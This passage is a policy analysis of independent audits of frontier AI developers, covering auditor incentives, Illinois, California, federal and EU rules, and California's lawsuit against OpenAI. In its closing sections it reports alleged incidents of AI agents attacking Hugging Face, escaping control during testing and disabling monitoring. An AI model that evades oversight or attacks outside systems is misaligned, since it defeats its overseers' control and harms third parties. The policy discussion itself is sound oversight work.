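METR has described its precautions as of February 2026. It gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see the model's output. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room display or a bet on a prediction market. Even telling someone that METR has no access to a model can reveal something. METR's computers run only approved programs, and it monitors its logs for signs of a stolen account.

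These are sensible measures, but attackers still stole a digital key from METR in 2026. Outsiders also know about the measures mainly from METR. Its SOC 2 Type I certification provides some independent evidence, but only about the design of the controls. METR says it has its security tested and audited at least once a year. It could publish a summary of the results, as it expects developers to do.

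Testing a model can also harm outsiders, as it did when another company's misconfigured testing environment let Anthropic's models reach real computer systems. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that on 13 October about 400 scientists called for strict containment by anyone who develops or tests models with advanced hacking abilities, with the models cut off from outside networks at first. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who did not sign, has blamed recent incidents mainly on engineering failures. His view does not justify exempting auditors from containment rules, since a misconfigured test is an engineering failure.

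Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts with only the access they need. This protects the weights but also makes it easier for the developer to see the tests and train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers promise not to look at the tests or train on them without consent. Evaluators could also add distinctive marker text to the tests and later check whether a model had learned it.

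### Who pays and who chooses

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. An agency lost business immediately if it was too strict, while the penalties for being too generous came years later and never threatened its survival.

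Some invented figures show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a strict report costs an auditor a client worth $1 million a year for five years. A lenient report carries a 10% risk of a fine of $745,000, which is what Scholl says the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to pay:

cost of a strict report = 5 × $1 million = $5 million

expected cost of a lenient report = 10% × $745,000 = $74,500

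Even the threat of losing its licence might not keep the auditor honest. If it has five such clients, the licence is worth $25 million over five years, and a 10% risk of losing it has an expected cost of $2.5 million. The regulator would have to catch at least one lenient report in five to make leniency unprofitable. The regulator would also have to be willing to close the auditor down. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

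Scholl was criticising a proposal by Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom. Under the proposal, the government would license private verifiers, and developers certified by those verifiers would gain some protection from liability. Freedman argued that this would separate the technical facts from the political choices. Licensing answers part of the objection, since a verifier that failed to meet the government's standards could lose its licence, but the credit rating agencies also had government approval.

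Brundage and colleagues share much of Scholl's concern. They say fees should not depend on the results, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also propose a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit, which would make leniency easier to detect. They warn against giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits.

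An outside body could also assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition meant to produce better methods. But the body could give more work to auditors whose findings held up when someone else repeated the audit, so they would compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing the client. Random assignment would also help unpaid evaluators like METR, which still need a developer's permission to come back even though they don't need its fees.

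Insurers might choose auditors better than developers do, because they lose money if an audit misses a risk they cover. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most likely to work for the everyday risks of using AI. An insurer has little basis for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Auditors of AI developers would struggle to stay below that limit. An auditor that worked equally for the six companies in the White House accord, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

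### The researchers' letter

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, set out conditions for evaluators' independence in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026). The document may be an earlier version of the letter that more than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October.

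The September letter says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them. It says each company should have several evaluating organisations, with the same level of access as its highly privileged employees and the ability to contact its board directly. Companies could redact evidence only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unfavourable report.

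Several signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from these terms. The letter doesn't say where the money should come from, though Scholl's comparison makes that the most urgent question. None of its five conditions concerns repairs, so a company could meet them all without fixing any faults.

### Finding enough auditors

An August article in Fortune (2026) argued that technical talent is not what independent verification lacks, since organisations like METR already exist. But it also acknowledged that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed a team as large as the one that inspected Huawei's code, they would need 228 people between them:

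6 × 38 = 228

Many people who could audit AI developers own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let others do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings. They also want to train academics, including graduate students, and to have large professional firms team up with specialists. Because auditors might refuse the riskiest cases for fear that the developer would sue over a bad report, Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for those who follow recognised good practice.

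Internal auditors could do some of the work, since they already have clearance, are there all year and add no new route for secrets to leave the company. They can also check every overdue repair, whereas an outside team would have time for only a few. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance alone. BP's experience at its refineries supports this view, since its own staff did almost all the audits there and the same faults kept returning. Internal auditors could sensibly follow every repair and report to the board, while outsiders retest a sample they choose themselves.

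### Audits that go out of date

An audit of a frontier developer can become misleading within days because AI services change so often. The inspectors of Huawei's code had trouble matching it to the equipment in use, even though Huawei's products changed much less often.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of a company about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine the company's culture and decision-making once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occurred. Software would continuously monitor the settings and behaviour of the models in use. In each report, auditors would state the conditions on which their conclusions depend, and the conclusions would lapse if those conditions changed. For example, a finding that an agent is safe with access only to a calendar would lapse if the company let the agent send email.

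It is difficult to decide which changes to a model should require a new audit. If every small update invalidated the audit, a company might postpone security repairs to keep its certificate, but a company that made the decision itself would have a reason to classify every update as small. Outsiders may be able to detect significant changes to a model's weights by querying it, but there has been little research on whether they could reliably detect changes to its instructions or filters. The field has no agreed threshold for a new audit, so for now companies and auditors have to set one in each contract.

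## Laws and agreements on audits of AI developers

Legislators have started to decide some questions that AI companies and their auditors now settle by contract. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. California created a voluntary scheme that September, and a bill in Congress would go further than either state. The European Union combines a voluntary code with legal powers over developers. Six American companies have signed an accord with the White House, but it is not enforceable in court.

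Most of these texts rely on a framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will manage catastrophic risks.

| | Illinois law | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | EU code and AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Large developers, every year | Nobody | Large developers every year; very large ones continuously | Code: signatories, model by model. Act: any developer the Commission chooses | Six signatories, voluntarily |
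| Against what | The law's rules on frameworks, and the company's own framework | State law | The company's framework; for very large developers, also whether it is adequate | The code and the AI Act | Internal controls |
| By whom | A third party the company hires | Recognised verifiers and registered auditors | A third party; for very large developers, a licensed verifier | Outside evaluators; the Commission or its experts | An external auditor |
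| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Unclear | Materials, records, staff and systems | The Commission can demand documents, the model and source code | No details |
| Right of reply | No provision | Unclear | Very large developers have 14 days to describe repairs | A hearing before any fine | No details |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Unclear | Summary and redacted report | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | No details |
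| Unrepaired finding | Fine if the company broke its framework | Unclear | The same, plus possible reassessment or emergency order | Order to reduce the risk, or a fine | No legal penalty |

### What Illinois requires

Illinois's audit duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (Cooley, 2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an engrossed bill that predates the governor's signature, so details found only there may have changed.

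Under that text, a framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, which also requires a developer to follow its own framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard the auditor applies. If it promises to keep out criminals but not foreign intelligence services, the auditor can confirm that it kept its promise, but has no clear duty to say that the promise was inadequate.

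A developer can also lower the standard it is audited against. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its protections were supposed to stop and called the change minor. In Illinois, a company that made a material change of this kind would have to publish it with a justification within 30 days, but the next auditor would then apply the weaker standard.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can impose security and confidentiality rules. The engrossed bill lets the developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The bill mentions materials but not staff or computer systems. An auditor could argue that good auditing practice, which the law also requires, includes interviews and tests, but a reluctant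 developer could dispute this.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to the auditor because the engrossed bill might not protect them if they do. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Someone in their position might be safer taking a concern to the attorney general than answering the auditor's questions.

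The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the kind of information examined, name the audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain any material departure from the rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It chooses the redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must explain them. Under the engrossed bill, even the attorney general can request only a redacted report, and no one is assigned to resolve disputes over what the company removed. The bill also doesn't provide for corrections to a draft, so the audit contract will determine how much influence the company has before it receives the final version.

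### Findings without a repair deadline

Under the engrossed Illinois bill, auditors recommend improvements, but developers do not have to respond to the recommendations or carry them out. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer skips the audit, fails to publish the report, makes misleading statements about its compliance or breaks its own framework. An audit finding therefore has legal consequences mainly when it shows that the developer broke a rule or a promise.

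Suppose a developer promises in its framework to close former contractors' accounts within a day, and the auditor finds nine still open after a month. The attorney general could sue. The case would be weaker if the developer had promised only to close accounts "promptly". If the auditor recommends a control that isn't in the framework, the developer can ignore the recommendation. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

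The fines are also small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, the higher figure is about two days' revenue:

$3 million ÷ $500 million × 365 days ≈ 2.2 days

Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a company's penalty for skipping its first audit might be no higher than the cost of the audit. Bad publicity and the threat of further lawsuits are probably better reasons to comply.

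Cooley compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The EU law goes further on repairs. A platform that receives an unfavourable audit has a month to report how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. Illinois could add this duty without giving auditors the power to order anything.

### California and New York

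California and New York require large AI developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither state requires an audit. Advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but neither final law included one. It is unclear why legislators dropped it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their use was, so the veto was not a judgment on audits.

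The main industry objection in Illinois was that auditors were not ready. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that no credible system of independent AI audits existed yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiations over the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement suggests that large developers can accept the audit requirement, and may also help explain why it has so few consequences.

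Two new California laws address the supply of auditors. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" and says it takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

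An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new state commission to write both minimum standards and stricter ones for systems that went well beyond the legal requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The signed law leaves the work to an existing agency. Developers can still decline to hire an auditor from the register, but the register could help companies covered by the Illinois law find a qualified one.

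### The bill in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would set two levels of scrutiny. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, though the auditor would have a clear right of access to staff and systems. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce.

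The verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. But the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could agree on every fact about a company's security and still disagree about whether its model passes, because one expected more medical discoveries from it.

The verifier would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report at the same time as the company, as in Britain's inspection of Huawei. The bill then sets a quick timetable:

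| Days after the company receives the report | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | The company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about each recommendation |
| Up to 7 days later | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | The company sends the government the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

A verifier can judge a repair plan within a week, but most repairs take longer to confirm. BP's Carson refinery used to mark items closed once it had a plan, and a verifier's approval at this stage could also give the false impression that the repairs were done. The bill partly addresses this by allowing, but not requiring, the Department of Commerce to order another assessment to check the repairs. If the verifier decides that a company's earlier account of its repairs has become inaccurate or misleading,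 it must also report this within seven days.

Officials could see the unredacted report and review any redaction that they or a state attorney general considered too broad. A company that broke these reporting rules or its own framework could be fined up to $1 million a day. Rejecting a recommendation would carry no separate fine. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, and fine anyone who disobeyed the suspension up to $10 million a day.

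That leaves out problems more serious than a minor fault but short of an emergency. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that proposed licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. If model weights were stolen, for example, the government would have to act before the thief used them. The bill would at least require developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights within 72 hours, whereas the engrossed Illinois text requires such a report only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury.

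Verifiers would have a good reason to report faults. They could lose their licence if a model they had approved later proved too dangerous, unless they had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate repair. They would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This might encourage them to accept the riskiest developers as clients, but it would leave the government as the main check on careless verification.

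### The bill's prospects

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

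The main dispute is about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits, so Illinois could lose its audit requirement. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, filling the gap that concerned Fathom. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

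OpenAI has supported federal rules in general terms. On 2 June it published a blueprint for them, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines. In July OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acted. Neither position commits OpenAI to licensed verifiers or emergency orders.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One of their new House leaders, Ted Lieu, is writing his own bill on AI testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), found interest in both parties but thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law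 uncertain.

### European powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to say which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The developer must also normally let qualified outside evaluators test each model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available.

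The code's outside evaluators assess models, so it does not create a yearly audit of the whole company. Its advantage is that it is backed by law. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers still apply to developers that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

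The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after giving it a chance to answer the preliminary findings. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, a hundred times the maximum Illinois fine for a repeated violation. But the Commission chooses when to investigate, so a developer could go years without an examination.

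The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and it asked about security practices the same month. It is unclear whether these requests were formal demands, which can lead to a fine if the answer is false. A written answer is only a starting point. The officials who supervised Y-12 had years of favourable written reports from its contractors.

### A promise to the president

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties, so a company could appoint an auditor, give it little access and still claim to have complied.

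A voluntary promise can still start a useful practice sooner than a law. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four assessors to the accord, more than a year before the first Illinois audit is due. A company can also face legal risk if it uses a promise to reassure the public and then breaks it. California is suing OpenAI partly over what the company said about its safety.

### Culture in court

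California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bonta blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

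OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported. No court has ruled on the allegations.

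California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes two legal claims, one under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and one for creating a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The judge will not have to decide directly whether OpenAI has a bad culture, but evidence about culture could still help the state. For example, a message in which a manager postponed a safeguard to meet a release date would suggest that the company knew about the danger.

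The state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce such messages and to let the state's lawyers question executives under oath. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by contrast, cannot even read the company's Slack. But a lawsuit is a poor way to get candid answers, because witnesses prepare with lawyers and know that a careless remark could cost their employer money. The two sides could also settle before the public sees the best evidence.

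The complaint relies heavily on what OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint cites the company's reports of agents that disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should write down less. The Baker panel avoided this problem by saying that it did not intend its findings for use in court. But if disclosure protected companies from lawsuits, a company could escape responsibility for any harm by publishing a report on it.

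California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted each reported loss of control as one violation, the penalty would be trivial:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant

The court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty. Someone would have to check that the company obeyed, and the court could appoint an independent monitor to do it.

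### Compulsory or voluntary audits

The best argument for compulsory audits is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer for them. Voluntary audits can also put a careful company at a disadvantage, because it risks embarrassment that its competitors avoid. A legal duty also makes the absence of a published audit more informative. Today it may mean that nobody has examined the developer, but from 2028 a large developer that publishes no audit will have broken Illinois law.

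Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer covered by the Illinois bill. Staff time and delayed releases could cost much more, and separate audits for several states would multiply these costs. The CCIA estimates that replacing state AI laws with federal ones would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure covers state AI laws in general and depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption. The engrossed Illinois bill addresses duplication more practically by letting a developer comply through an equivalent federal audit.

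The risk of leaks is more serious, as the theft of a digital key from METR showed. A law could require auditors to protect what they learn as carefully as the developer does, though few small organisations could afford defences against a foreign intelligence service.

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there were no agreed criteria for auditing frontier AI at the start of 2026. Requiring audits before such criteria exist may help produce them, because auditors learn how to write standards partly by carrying out audits, and companies have less reason to pay for audits while they remain optional. MultiState calculated that the 2028 start date gave the field about a year and a half to prepare. That is probably too little time to agree how to measure a company's culture, though it is enough to agree how to check who can copy a model's weights.

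The hardest objection to answer is that a weak audit could be worse than none. A customer who reads that a developer passed its Illinois audit may assume that a foreign state could not steal the model, even if the auditor confirmed only that the company followed a modest framework. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to state in the published summary which attackers its framework was meant to stop and which systems the auditor did not see.
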